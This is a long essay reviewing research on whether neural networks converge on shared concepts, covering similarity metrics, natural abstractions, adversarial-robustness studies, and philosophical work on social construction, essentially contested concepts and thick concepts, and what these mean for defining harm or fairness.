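The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a global score that ignores exact distances. The paper builds a minimum spanning tree for each network, which is the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the items, and counts the links the two trees share.

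In the six-item example, both trees link cat, dog, wolf, forest, lake and boat in that order. All five links match, even though the link from wolf to forest is 7 units long in one network and 1 in the other. For all 204 real pairs of models, the overlap between trees was above chance, even after the correction. The overlap also had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the nearest-neighbour score, so the agreement is not confined to small neighbourhoods.

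You et al. then reduced the weight of a shared neighbour or link if the networks disagreed about its length. When a 10% disagreement cut the weight to about 0.4, 39% of the neighbour score and 35% of the tree score remained. When a 1% disagreement cut it as much, only about 6% of each remained. Few measurements would pass such a strict test, so the low scores alone are weak evidence. The better evidence is that more capable models also lost much of their lead in alignment as the test became stricter.

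In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation. They suppose that each item has a small number of attributes, and that a network represents the item roughly as a weighted sum of vectors for those attributes. A wolf might be furry, wild and four-legged. Two good networks could agree on these attributes but give "wild" different weights. Items that share many attributes would be neighbours in both networks, though the exact distances would differ.

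To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary had 16,384 features, with between 32 and 128 active for each input. Across 30 representations, the nearest-neighbour scores were usually higher for these features than for the original activity, especially between image and text models. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more about common words than rare ones, as expected if networks learn rare words less precisely.

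This is some of the best evidence that networks share something like concepts, rather than only a general arrangement of inputs. But sparse autoencoders can split the same activity into different features depending on how researchers train them. The largest models tested also had only 4 billion parameters, and the result doesn't show that the shared attributes are ones people would name.

### How the inputs change the answer

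In a set of 1,024 photographs, the closest match to a car may be whatever other vehicle the set includes. An image network and a language network can then produce the same match simply because the set contains nothing closer. With a million photographs, the image network's closest match might be a car in the same pose, while the language network's might be a caption describing the same model of car seen from another side.

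*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with k fixed at 10, the score between an image network and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large sets. When k was always 1% of the set, agreement between images and text stayed stable as the set grew.

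The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items are also about the nearest 1%, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement Gröger and colleagues found is really agreement about broad categories. The networks agree that something is a car, but they organise cars differently. Agreement about broad categories is enough for a definition meant to separate animals from vehicles, but separating manslaughter from murder requires much more agreement.

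Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia images. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, recent models did not continue the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported.

The correlation between language models' test scores and their alignment with a vision model depends partly on the captions. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 language models with a vision model on several sets of images. Scores on a general knowledge test correlated with alignment at 0.46 on short, noisy Wikipedia captions and at 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. When they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59, so length was not the main cause of the difference. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with alignment.

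Better captions close only part of the gap. In the tests by Herbst and colleagues, separately trained image and text models scored a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Koepke and colleagues tested captions of up to about 500 words and found that agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words.

Even a good caption leaves out much of the scene, and some language models are more sensitive than others to which details it mentions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) uses several captions of each scene to estimate and remove this effect. With single captions, a text model with 22 million parameters was more aligned with a vision model than any of the 7-billion-parameter models tested. After the correction, it fell behind every model in the Pythia family on video clips. A ranking of models by alignment can therefore depend on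 the choice of captions.

A high score may be a false positive for convergence if it stays just as high after shuffling or for networks with random, untrained weights, or if it falls sharply when researchers add more inputs of the same type. A low score can also mislead if the captions omit most of what is in the pictures. The score for two networks of the same kind is a useful upper comparison, because even they rarely come close to 1.

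### Swapping parts between networks

Another approach tests whether one network can use another's representations. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tried this with world models, which predict what happens in an environment after a given action. They trained predictors for five simulated tasks, including steering through a maze and pushing an object. Each predictor took its input from an existing vision network, which stayed fixed during training.

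Predictors attached to three families of transformer-based vision networks, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE, generally became more alike during training. A predictor attached to ResNet, an older design based on convolutions, did not clearly become more like them. Early in training, the predictors were usually less alike than the vision networks that fed them, and they often grew more alike later, so their similarity wasn't simply inherited from those networks.

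Li and colleagues then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, and trained only small adapters to connect them. In the maze, a hybrid with a DINOv2 front half and a SigLIP back half reached the goal 90% of the time, while each original model always reached it. In a harder task with a wall, this hybrid succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 90% and 86% for the originals. Hybrids with an MAE front half succeeded only 2% and 0% of the time on the harder task. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the MAE model's weaker performance on that task, since an adapter cannot supply information that the front half never learned.

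Some theoretical work also examines when good prediction should lead to shared structure. Alice and Bob's models of a coin show that two models can make identical predictions without sharing structure. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies machines that receive actions, update a hidden state and produce outputs. One machine might print 0, 1, 0, 1 using two hidden states, and another might print the same sequence using four. Merging some of the larger machine's states gives the smaller machine, and in this sense the larger machine contains the smaller one.

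Cifuentes shows that some machines with identical behaviour cannot be simplified to a common machine, even approximately. But if the machines are linear and as small as possible, nearly identical behaviour implies nearly identical structure, at least when a finite machine can produce that behaviour. Under mild conditions, the same holds for the smallest machines whose current state, action and output determine the next state. These results support convergence only if trained networks contain machines of these kinds. Earlier experiments found partial evidence of the second kind, but Cifuentes knows of none that has found the linear kind.

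### What a shared representation is about

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that two networks don't necessarily share the concept "wolf" just because they group the same photographs and captions together. They use a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If the sight of a dog usually causes some internal state, but a horse in bad light causes it too, the causes don't settle whether the state represents dogs or "dogs or badly lit horses".

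The same problem affects comparisons between networks. If every wolf in a set of photographs stands in snow, and every caption mentions the snow, two networks could group the wolves together because both represent wolves or because both represent snowy scenes. A different similarity score wouldn't help, since any score computed from the networks' activity on these photographs would be the same in either case.

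Landau and Keren mainly object to the claim that convergence reveals the structure of reality. They accept that models may develop similar and useful structures. Using convergence to support a definition requires more than similarity and usefulness, because the shared structure might represent, for example, words that often appear near "harm" rather than harm itself.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* interprets the evidence more favorably. It argues that the relations shared by representations of languages, images and sound reveal a structure in meaning itself, and that this conclusion does not require Plato's metaphysics. But relations alone are not enough to distinguish wolves from snow if the two always occur together.

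A better reply is to look at how a network uses its representations, as Landau and Keren themselves suggest. They draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a state's content depends partly on the role it has acquired, through learning or otherwise, in guiding successful behaviour. Researchers can investigate this role by tracing which later parts of a network use a state, or by changing the state and seeing how the network's behaviour changes. The hybrid world models are an early step towards this, because they could reach a goal only if the back half could use what the front half encoded.

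Success still leaves some ambiguity about what a model represents. A planner might avoid walls by representing them as walls or as edges of grey areas, and both would work in a simulation where all walls are grey. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by testing cases where they would lead to different behavior, such as a red wall, a wolf on grass or a dog in snow. Such tests may be enough to judge a definition if they cover its intended uses, though they may not satisfy a philosopher who wants to know what representation is.

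### Few tests of agency or value

Most of this evidence comes from photographs and captions, which are suited to studying concepts like "dog" and "boat". The world-model study used simulated tasks that involve actions, but Li and colleagues did not look for a concept of an agent.

*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) found that brains and language models both represent meaning in a way that depends only partly on which language expresses it. It suggests that cultures may converge on some concept of a "parent" because many have similar family structures. This may be an example of a social concept that converges, though the study offers it as an explanation and not as a separate finding.

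*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), one of two studies that deal directly with moral concepts, used short descriptions of situations to compare the activity inside language models with human moral judgements. The models distinguished kinds of moral concern much as people did. However, the models had learned from human writing, so the result may be better evidence about shared training data than about morality.

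*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) looked for directions in a model's activity that correspond to different moral concepts. It compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.26 for moral concepts and 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral ones, so the moral concepts had something in common. The pattern of similarities did not detectably match a standard division in moral psychology between concerns about individuals and concerns that bind groups together. All the models came from one family, OLMo, so this is weak evidence about whether independently trained models would form the same concepts.

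A more direct test could use written cases that different versions of a concept classify differently. For fairness, researchers could describe workers who lose the same job for different reasons, and check whether independently trained models group the cases by outcome or by reason. For agency, they could use descriptions of people, thermostats, companies and markets. The models' classifications might match for people and thermostats but differ for markets, where the proposed definitions of an agent also give different answers.

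## Whether convergence comes from the world or from similar learners

Suppose ten language models all classify dismissals by the employer's reason rather than by the outcome. Perhaps reasons best predict what happens after a dismissal, so any good learner would use them. Or perhaps the ten models learned from the same court reports and newspapers. The models would agree in either case, but only the first explanation is a reason to expect the same classification from a learner that learned from different sources.

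### Sensors, surroundings, limits and goals

Harwood (2024) argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that learners converge almost entirely because of similarities between them rather than facts about the world. Harwood examines four conditions and shows that changing any one of them can make agreement disappear.

The concepts a learner forms depend on its sensors, its surroundings and its own limits. If two systems explore the same world with the same goals, but one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, only the first will form the concept "blue". Someone who has spent a lifetime on North Sentinel Island has no concept of a laptop. Harwood doubts that a tarantula would acquire the concept of Bulgaria even with extensive exposure to the country's history and politics.

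Few people would count any of these as a serious objection to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Goals are harder to dismiss, and Harwood uses a game to isolate them. The board is a six-by-six grid of squares, each black or white. The player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square under it. At the end, the player scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. The board then resets at random.

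A player with plenty of memory could store a separate rule for every square, but a player with little memory does better with two rules, one for the top half and one for the bottom half, so it has a use for those two abstractions. If an otherwise identical player scores for white squares on the outer rim and black squares in the inner four-by-four block, it will use "rim" and "middle" instead.

The two sets of categories are independent. In both the top and bottom halves, eight of the 18 squares belong to the middle block, so knowing which half a square is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim.

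Harwood concludes that the hypothesis must be qualified by all four conditions, which brings it close to the trivial claim that identical learners form identical concepts. But the game's design favours this conclusion. If each square starts with an independent random colour, no part of the board carries information about any other part, so there is nothing for a natural latent to explain and the categories can only come from the players' goals. In a gas or a forest, the parts do carry information about one another, and the game doesn't show that goals would override that structure.

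### What a more capable learner needs

In the comments on Harwood's post, a defender of the hypothesis agreed that learners need similar surroundings but rejected the other three conditions. The defender argued that learners with different sensors can still converge, but need more ability. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human science improved. Another commenter mentioned Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but learned to speak using her other senses.

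The defender accepted that it would count against the hypothesis if learners with different goals and limits failed to converge, as long as the goals reward general-purpose ability and the learners have it. On this view, each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. Narrow learners use different parts of the set, but a learner that can pursue almost any goal needs nearly all of it. Such a learner could avoid abstractions by simulating everything at the quantum level, but this might take exponentially more computation or data.

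General knowledge can be more useful to learners who discover their goals late, as Wentworth argued in a conversation published by Soto (2024) in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*. In a game where players learn how to win only near the end, it makes sense to spend the early part gathering resources and information that would help with many possible goals. Players who end up with different goals would then have learned much the same things. Whether this happens still depends on the world. Harwood's board has 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) possible target patterns, and a player who had to be ready for any of them would gain nothing from tracking halves or rims.

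The defender's set may also be so large that no learner would need nearly all of it. Adragna points out that every subset of a collection of dogs may have its own natural latent, and twenty dogs form more than a million subsets.

The theorem that general agents must contain a model of their world gives the defender some support. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* reports that Cifuentes has worked to extend it to partly hidden worlds. But a world model need not use human-like concepts, as the molecular simulation of a forest shows.

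Another commenter put both of Harwood's players on the same board. To predict the second player's moves, the first now has to learn "rim" and "middle", even though neither category helps with its own score. The mathematics of natural latents supports this reply. Suppose an observer finds a completed board and doesn't know which player finished it. The observer can identify the player from either the left side or the right side alone. Once the player is known, neither side adds any information about the other. The player's identity is therefore an exact natural latent. Categories that came from one player's goals are now part of the world that other learners must predict.

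Human concepts could be natural for machines in this way, because people are part of the world that machines have to deal with. Harwood's example of honeybees suggests a limit. Researchers worked out what the bees' dances mean, but only because they set out to, and it took years. A learner that could acquire a concept may not have it yet, so an engineer who looks for the concept inside a trained system may not find it. The defender also needs a measure of ability that doesn't depend on the concepts in question. Otherwise, anyone could dismiss a learner that lacks a supposedly natural concept as not capable enough.

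### The choice of scale in thermodynamics

An objection raised in 2026 concerns the hypothesis's best example, the box of gas. To define the entropy of a gas, physicists count the microscopic arrangements that fit what an observer can measure. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so physicists have to divide the infinitely many arrangements into cells before they can count them. The motion of the molecules doesn't determine the size of the cells. If physicists use the exact probabilities instead of dividing the arrangements into cells, the entropy of an isolated gas never rises. The objection is that if even thermodynamics depends on an observer's choices, nobody can identify natural abstractions from the physics alone.

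This objection is stronger against entropy than against Wentworth's example, which uses energy, volume and the number of molecules, none of which requires cells. Even for entropy, using smaller cells normally just adds a constant, which cancels out when physicists compare two states of the same gas.

The choice of time scale matters more. In the first few milliseconds after someone knocks the box, pressure waves help predict the gas's behavior. Once they die away, only the totals help. Over several days, heat leaks through the walls, and the temperature of the room becomes a better guide than the energy the gas started with. So observers interested in milliseconds will use different variables from those interested in days. If they choose the same time scale, though, the gas determines which variables work. More generally, the world can lead learners to the same variables if they are trying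 to answer the same question, but it doesn't ensure that they are.

### Shared training data

Today's AI models are trained to answer mostly the same questions because people produced their data. Cameras record the light that human eyes can see, and people photograph and write about things that interest them. James Betker, who trained generative models at OpenAI, observed that with enough size and training time, nearly every model trained on the same dataset "converges to the same point". He concluded that the dataset, not the architecture, determines a model's behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2024). If so, agreement between models trained on the web may only reflect what is on the web.

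Researchers have varied some of these conditions. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reviews evidence that networks develop similar representations from different random starting points, and that a rotation can align word representations from different languages. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained on photographs of objects learn representations similar to those of networks trained on photographs of places. But both sets show the world at a human scale, through cameras, as people chose to frame it. The same review warns that researchers who study trained networks may really be studying the structure of the data.

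Large models cannot be fully independent of one another, as *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges, but the paper offers two useful controls. Untrained networks with the same architecture showed almost no similarity, so architecture alone could not explain the agreement. The paper also compared vision models with language models, whose training data overlap little. This second control is weaker than it looks, because the people who photograph cars also write about them. The paper leaves open how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared structure in the world.

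*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found signs that word statistics explain some of the agreement. Three of the four models tested reliably grouped words on related topics, which often occur together in text. Only one reliably grouped disguised synonyms, which share a meaning but look different. A model that had learned the meanings should have grouped both. Contrary to Betker's conclusion, the models' architectural family also predicted their alignment better than their data source did. Four models are too few to be conclusive, and models of similar design often have similar training, which makes the effect of architecture hard to isolate.

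Chemistry provides a cleaner comparison. Some models receive a molecule as a string of letters, some as a graph and others as atoms in three dimensions, yet their representations of small molecules are highly similar. The molecules' physical structure is a plausible cause of this similarity. No comparable evidence exists for fairness, because all the data about fairness come from people.

### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

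Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher at Charles University in Prague, proposed a weaker hypothesis that accepts the evidence of agreement without attributing the agreement mainly to the world. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (Kulveit, 2026) compares concepts to body shapes. Sharks and dolphins look alike because both have to swim fast through water without wasting energy, but their shape also depends on having a spine. Squid hunt in the same water but have no spine, and they look completely different. Similarly, different learners may form the same concept under similar pressures, and stop doing so when the pressures or the design of the learner change.

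The proposal predicts that aliens in our universe should discover arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. If they also live at our scale, where metres, seconds and kilograms are convenient units, they should have concepts like containers, tools and perhaps agents. Kulveit would expect them to share concepts like money and promises if they studied human data.

Experiments on today's models rarely separate the two hypotheses, since both predict that similar learners will agree. Their predictions differ when the learners are less alike. One commenter on Kulveit's post objected that the pressures that matter are practically universal, because every learner has to predict well and save time and memory. If those two pressures are enough to produce a concept, there is little practical difference between "convergent" and "natural". But if learners also need the same eyesight or training data,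 the natural abstraction hypothesis becomes a weaker and less interesting claim. The objection therefore makes the dispute an empirical question about how many pressures a particular concept needs.

### Agreement that fails under pressure

Kulveit's main evidence comes from image classifiers. A good classifier and a person nearly always agree about which ordinary photographs show apples. But an attacker can alter the pixels slightly so that the classifier labels the picture a toaster with high confidence, even though a person still sees an apple. These altered pictures, called adversarial examples, show that the classifier's concept of an apple differs from the human one in ways that ordinary pictures seldom reveal.

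Adversarial examples made for one network often fool other networks, including networks with different architectures, but they fool people far less. So networks can agree with one another on pictures where they disagree with people. The networks may share an error, or they may have found patterns that help classify photographs but that people can't see. In both cases, agreement among networks is poor evidence that they have the human concept.

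In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to bring the two concepts closer together. People see an object from many distances and with constant small eye movements, whereas a classifier usually receives one sharp, fixed image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore gave the classifier several versions of each picture at once, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise and shifts. They also combined predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car often leaves earlier layers still predicting dog.

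Attacks on the new classifier often produced changes that made sense to people. One attack, for example, turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and adding spikes. Kulveit infers that human-like visual concepts depend on having to recognise things at several scales. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also reported that the classifier resisted attacks well. When attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, it still labelled about 72% of pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and about 48% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred.

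A better attack overcame most of that resistance. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that the classifier's randomness and its way of combining predictions had made adversarial examples hard to find, though plenty existed. They created adversarial examples using a simpler version without the final combining step, averaging over the randomness, and then used them against the full classifier.

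| Pictures | Correct without attack | Correct under the standard attack | Correct under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89% | 62% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64% | 48% | 14% |

The starting figure for CIFAR-10 is 62% because Zhang and colleagues used the publicly released code, not the larger model behind the 72% result.

Training at several resolutions seems to make many of the changes look more meaningful to people. It did not produce a classifier that agrees with people under pressure, so the experiment gives only limited support to Kulveit's inference. Zhang and colleagues point out that changes people can interpret do not prove that a classifier is robust. The observation about ordinary classifiers still holds, and Kulveit worries that a model's concept of goodness could fail in the same way once a powerful system optimises for it.

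### Concepts that depend on the mind that has them

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects convergence to vary with the kind of concept. In a comment on Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he wrote that an AI might well have something like the human concept of an electron, which is useful purely for prediction. Concepts about possible actions would match less well, because a machine can do different things than a human can. "Reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the inner workings of the mind that uses them, would differ most.

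"Easy to understand" is a reflective concept because it depends on effort, and a machine may have nothing that corresponds to human effort. The machine might instead sort problems by which of its methods can solve them. The discussion under the post lists "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that are not reflective in this sense. Marriage is a social institution, but to a machine it is a fact about the environment.

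The definition implies a simple check, which is to change the learner but not the environment and see whether the concept's boundary moves. The boundary of "easy textbook" moves because the same book can be easy for one reader and hard for another, whereas the boundary of "apple" stays the same for every observer.

Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective. One reply was that a machine that predicts people must model their inner workings, so it may need their values as variables even if it doesn't share them. This argument parallels the two-player board and makes Yudkowsky's distinction less decisive for machines that study humans closely. Wentworth also expects most human concepts to translate, but gave perhaps a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right.

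### A test for the source of agreement

When learners seem to converge on a concept, these arguments suggest first changing one condition at a time while keeping the others as similar as possible.

| What to change | Possible comparison | What a loss of agreement would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A colour camera and a depth sensor in the same rooms | The concept depends on what the learner can detect |
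| Goals | Players with different scoring rules in the same simulated world | The concept serves particular goals |
| Data | Language models trained on texts from separate communities | The concept reflects what one group of writers shared |
| Architecture | A transformer and a convolutional network trained on the same pictures | The concept depends on the learner's design |

Agreement may still come from similarities between the learners even if it survives changing each condition separately. For example, if either shared data or a shared design is enough to make two networks agree, changing only the data or only the design will not remove the agreement. Researchers therefore also need to change several conditions together. To test the claim about capable learners, they could compare players who know their goals from the start with players who discover them late.

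It helps to include concepts whose status is fairly clear. One of Harwood's commenters contrasts distance with the metre. Other cultures measured in cubits or stadia, but all needed some notion of distance. In a sound test, "distance" should appear across cultures and "metre" should not. If both do, the training texts were probably not independent.

Researchers should also check whether the learners use the information they share. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with similar representations can still reason differently, because the shared part of those representations may contain task-relevant information that the models do not use.

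The last step is to optimise against the shared concept, by searching for small input changes that alter one learner's classification but not the other's, and for inputs that one learner scores as the most extreme examples of the concept. Even without this optimisation, the choice of inputs affects how much learners agree. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measured how much vision models agreed about individual images, and used those measurements to select images that raised or lowered agreement between vision and language models.

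Failing to find disagreements between two learners is good evidence that they agree only if the search was likely to find any that existed. Zhang and colleagues checked the original attack by modifying the classifier so that every picture had an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real classifier were weak evidence that it had no adversarial examples. The same check would work for a concept like harm if researchers planted disagreements between two models and counted how many the search found. If a strong search does find disagreements, the shared concept may still be good enough for describing ordinary cases, but it would be a poor target for a system that optimises, which would tend to produce the cases where the learners disagree.

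## What it means for a concept to be socially constructed or contested

The translation theorem gives "natural" a fairly exact meaning. "Socially constructed" needs one too, because people use the phrase for several different claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

According to the philosopher Ian Hacking's *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), nearly everyone who calls X a social construction holds that X need not have existed, or need not be as it is, because social events produced it and the nature of things did not require it. Many add that X is bad, and some that we would be better off without it. Neither addition follows from the core claim. For example, the rules of chess could easily have been different, but hardly anyone wants to abolish them.

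Hacking also noticed that people call something socially constructed only when it seems inevitable. There are books on the social construction of danger, gender and quarks, but nobody writes one about banks, money or the British monarchy, since everyone knows that people set those up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008) calls the obvious cases, such as being a US senator, overt constructions and the surprising ones covert. Race, gender and some mental illnesses are the usual candidates for covert construction. How often writers call something constructed is therefore a poor guide to how much it depends on society.

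### Constructing an idea and constructing a thing

Hacking discusses a book about the social construction of women refugees. The book is about the category "woman refugee", not the wars and persecution that drive women from their homes, which are obviously social events. Canadian legislators, lawyers, social workers and activists had made "woman refugee" a recognised kind of person, and they might not have done so. A woman who falls outside the category may be deported, so applicants learn which characteristics they have to show.

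Writers often confuse an idea with the thing it describes. Hacking admits he did this when he wrote that child abuse was a real evil before the concept was constructed, but that "it" was nevertheless constructed. The evil was the behaviour, and people constructed the concept. The literary theorist Stanley Fish made a worse mistake when he defended the claim that quarks are social constructions. He argued that balls and strikes in baseball are both constructed and real, so quarks can be too. But strikes wouldn't exist without the rules of baseball, whereas quarks, if they exist, don't depend on physicists. Physicists constructed the theory of quarks, just as Ptolemy helped to construct a theory that put the Earth at the centre of the universe without constructing such a universe.

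### Causal and constitutive construction

The philosopher Sally Haslanger distinguishes two ways that things can depend on society. As *Social Kinds, Conceptual Analysis, and the Operative Concept* explains her terms, a property is *causally* constructed if social factors help cause it. It is *constitutively* constructed if defining it requires mentioning its role in some social structure.

*Theorizing with a Purpose* (Haslanger 2015) gives the example of cockapoos, which exist because people wanted dogs that wouldn't trigger their allergies and so bred one that sheds very little. Cockapoos are therefore causally constructed, but a biologist could still define them by their ancestry and coat without mentioning allergies or pet owners, whereas any definition of a landlord has to mention property and rent.

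The two differ in whether the thing could exist without people. It is wildly unlikely but possible that someone crossing a heath would find an object just like a watch that had always been there, whereas there could not be a cocktail party that no one had ever taken to be a party.

Haslanger's example of a dog park shows that a definition can use only physical measurements and still contain a social choice. A town sets aside an area for little dogs and decides that a little dog is one under 20 pounds. The decision is social, but whether a particular dog qualifies depends only on its weight. Following the philosopher Brian Epstein, Haslanger says that the decision *anchors* the kind and the weight *grounds* it. Someone with a scale could sort every dog in town correctly without knowing why the limit is 20 pounds. Owners might still argue that a frail old dog of 22 pounds belongs with the little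 ones, and weighing the dog would not settle that disagreement.

A further difficulty is that some constructions are covert. Part of what people mean by "cocktail party" is plausibly that the guests recognise it as one. But many people who use the word "race" believe that races are biological, so dependence on social recognition can't be part of what they mean by it. Some constructionists reply that people can refer to a social kind while believing it is biological, just as they referred to H₂O for thousands of years before any chemist knew water's composition. This reply relies on a disputed theory of how words refer. If the reply is right, we can't find out whether something is constructed by asking people what they mean by the word for it.

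### Facts that exist because people accept them

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known account of constitutive construction. *The Construction of Social Reality* (Smith and Searle, 2003) uses the planet Earth as an example of a brute fact, which can exist without human institutions, and Utah as an example of an institutional fact, which can't. People create institutional facts by accepting rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, certain pieces of paper (X) count as money (Y) in the United States (C). *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics* explains that this shared recognition gives the paper a status that lets people pay with it.

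Institutional facts are not matters of opinion. If the rent is $850, a tenant who believes it is $700 is wrong. Rent exists only because people have institutions such as leases, but given those institutions, its amount is as objective as a dog's weight. *Social Ontology* (2006) calls features like rent observer-relative and contrasts them with observer-independent ones such as mass and photosynthesis.

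Other philosophers and economists model an institution as a stable solution to a coordination problem, rather than starting from accepted rules. A shopkeeper takes banknotes because she expects her suppliers to take them, and they take them because they expect the same of others. The choice between these accounts matters for formal modelling because it affects what data a learner needs. A learner could detect expectations of this kind just from what people buy, sell and refuse, whereas an accepted rule may be visible only in what people think and say.

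### Categories that change the people in them

Some categories change the people they describe, which Hacking calls the looping effect. Experts describe a kind of person, and schools, clinics or courts begin to treat people according to that description. Those people change in response, so the experts' knowledge of them goes out of date and the category has to change too.

Hacking calls categories such as hyperactivity *interactive* because labelling people with them can change those people. Schools once put children labelled hyperactive in rooms designed to remove every stimulus, with desks far apart, bare walls, curtained windows and a teacher in a plain black dress. Being put in such a room could change a child who had never heard the label. Hacking contrasts interactive categories with *indifferent* ones such as quark, since calling something a quark makes no difference to it.

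The anthropologist Mary Douglas raised microbes as a possible counterexample, since they evolve resistance to the drugs people use against them. Hacking replied that microbes don't adapt because they are aware of what people are doing. That preserves the distinction, but for a learner the awareness may matter less than the change itself, since a model trained on the bacteria of 1950 would also be out of date. Awareness does, however, let people respond to the definition itself, as applicants for refugee status do when they learn what officials are looking for.

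Looping also limits what convergence can show. Two learners trained on the same school records from 1970 might agree perfectly about hyperactive children and still be wrong about children with the diagnosis today. Hacking thinks looping is a basic difference between the social and natural sciences, though other philosophers dispute how it works and whether it marks such a clear boundary.

### Gallie's test for an essentially contested concept

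A socially constructed concept need not be controversial. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1955) describes a particular kind of controversy, called essential contestedness, and gives seven conditions for it. The table applies these conditions to fairness and temperature.

| Condition | Fairness | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Using the concept credits something with value | Yes, "fair" is praise | No, 30 °C is neither good nor bad in itself |
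| The valued thing has several parts | Yes, including reasons, procedures and outcomes | No, it is one quantity |
| People can reasonably weight the parts differently | Yes | No |
| The concept is open to revision as circumstances change | Yes, as with new grounds of discrimination | Only as physics improves |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use | Yes, as in the argument over COMPAS | No |
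| All sides appeal to a shared original example, or exemplar | Doubtful | No |
| Their competition helps to sustain or improve what the exemplar achieved | Doubtful | No |

Pennanen quotes Gallie's wording of the first condition, that the concept must credit "some kind of valued achievement".

Fairness meets the next two conditions easily. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human--computer interaction* sets out six conceptions of justice, which give different answers about what people are owed, on what basis, and who is included. It then describes how COMPAS, the score that courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, would change under each. On a strict free-market view, the system would stop predicting crimes and put a price on liberty, much as American bail already does. On a socialist view, it would consider need, including what detention does to a person's job,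 home and relationships. These systems would do different things, rather than measure the same quantity more or less accurately.

An exemplar for fairness is harder to find. *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism* (Evnine, 2014) argues that this condition, which other interpreters downplay or dismiss, is the key to Gallie's theory. Unless both sides mean to be faithful to the same thing, they might not be disagreeing at all, just using one word for two things, as people do with river banks and savings banks. Supporters of rival forms of democracy can point to a shared history of revolts and reforms. The nearest equivalent for fairness is probably the principle, traced to Aristotle, that like cases should be treated alike. But that is a principle and not an achievement, and the argument is largely about which cases are alike. Fairness therefore meets five of the conditions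 comfortably and the other two only on a generous reading. *When I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) points out that not every contested concept is essentially contested.

Temperature was once controversial too. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagree in between, and early physicists could not say which was right. The argument ended after careful experiments and, later, a thermodynamic definition that doesn't depend on any particular liquid. A dispute is essential in Gallie's sense only if nothing like this could end it, so calling a dispute essential is a strong claim about the future. Moral disputes can also end, as the argument over whether slavery could be just has almost everywhere.

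### Thick concepts

Words like "cruel", "brave" and "brutal" describe and evaluate at the same time. The philosopher Bernard Williams called such concepts thick, in contrast to thin ones like "good" and "right", which evaluate but describe little. Calling a teacher cruel condemns him and also gives some idea of what he did.

The philosopher John McDowell doubted that a thick concept such as cruelty can always be separated into a description and an attitude. If it could, a formal definition could capture the description and leave the attitude to people. "Cruel" might then mean "causes suffering knowingly and without need", with disapproval added. McDowell thought that someone who didn't understand why people condemn cruelty might be unable to apply the word to new cases, because cruel acts need not share any feature that neutral language could pick out. A teacher who reads a shy pupil's diary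 aloud is cruel, and so is a guard who leaves a prisoner's meal just out of reach, but a dentist who drills without anaesthetic because there is none isn't. Even "without need" in the proposed definition requires a judgement about which reasons are good enough.

Critics reply that people learn the word from a limited number of cases and then mostly agree about new ones, so they must be responding to some features of those cases, however complicated. A machine could learn the same pattern by modelling people's evaluations without sharing their disapproval, much as an anthropologist can learn to predict what a community will treat as taboo. Both sides can accept that a learner that ignored human reactions would probably apply the word to the wrong cases.

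Thick concepts are not all contested. Hardly anyone disputes that it is cruel to torture a cat for fun.

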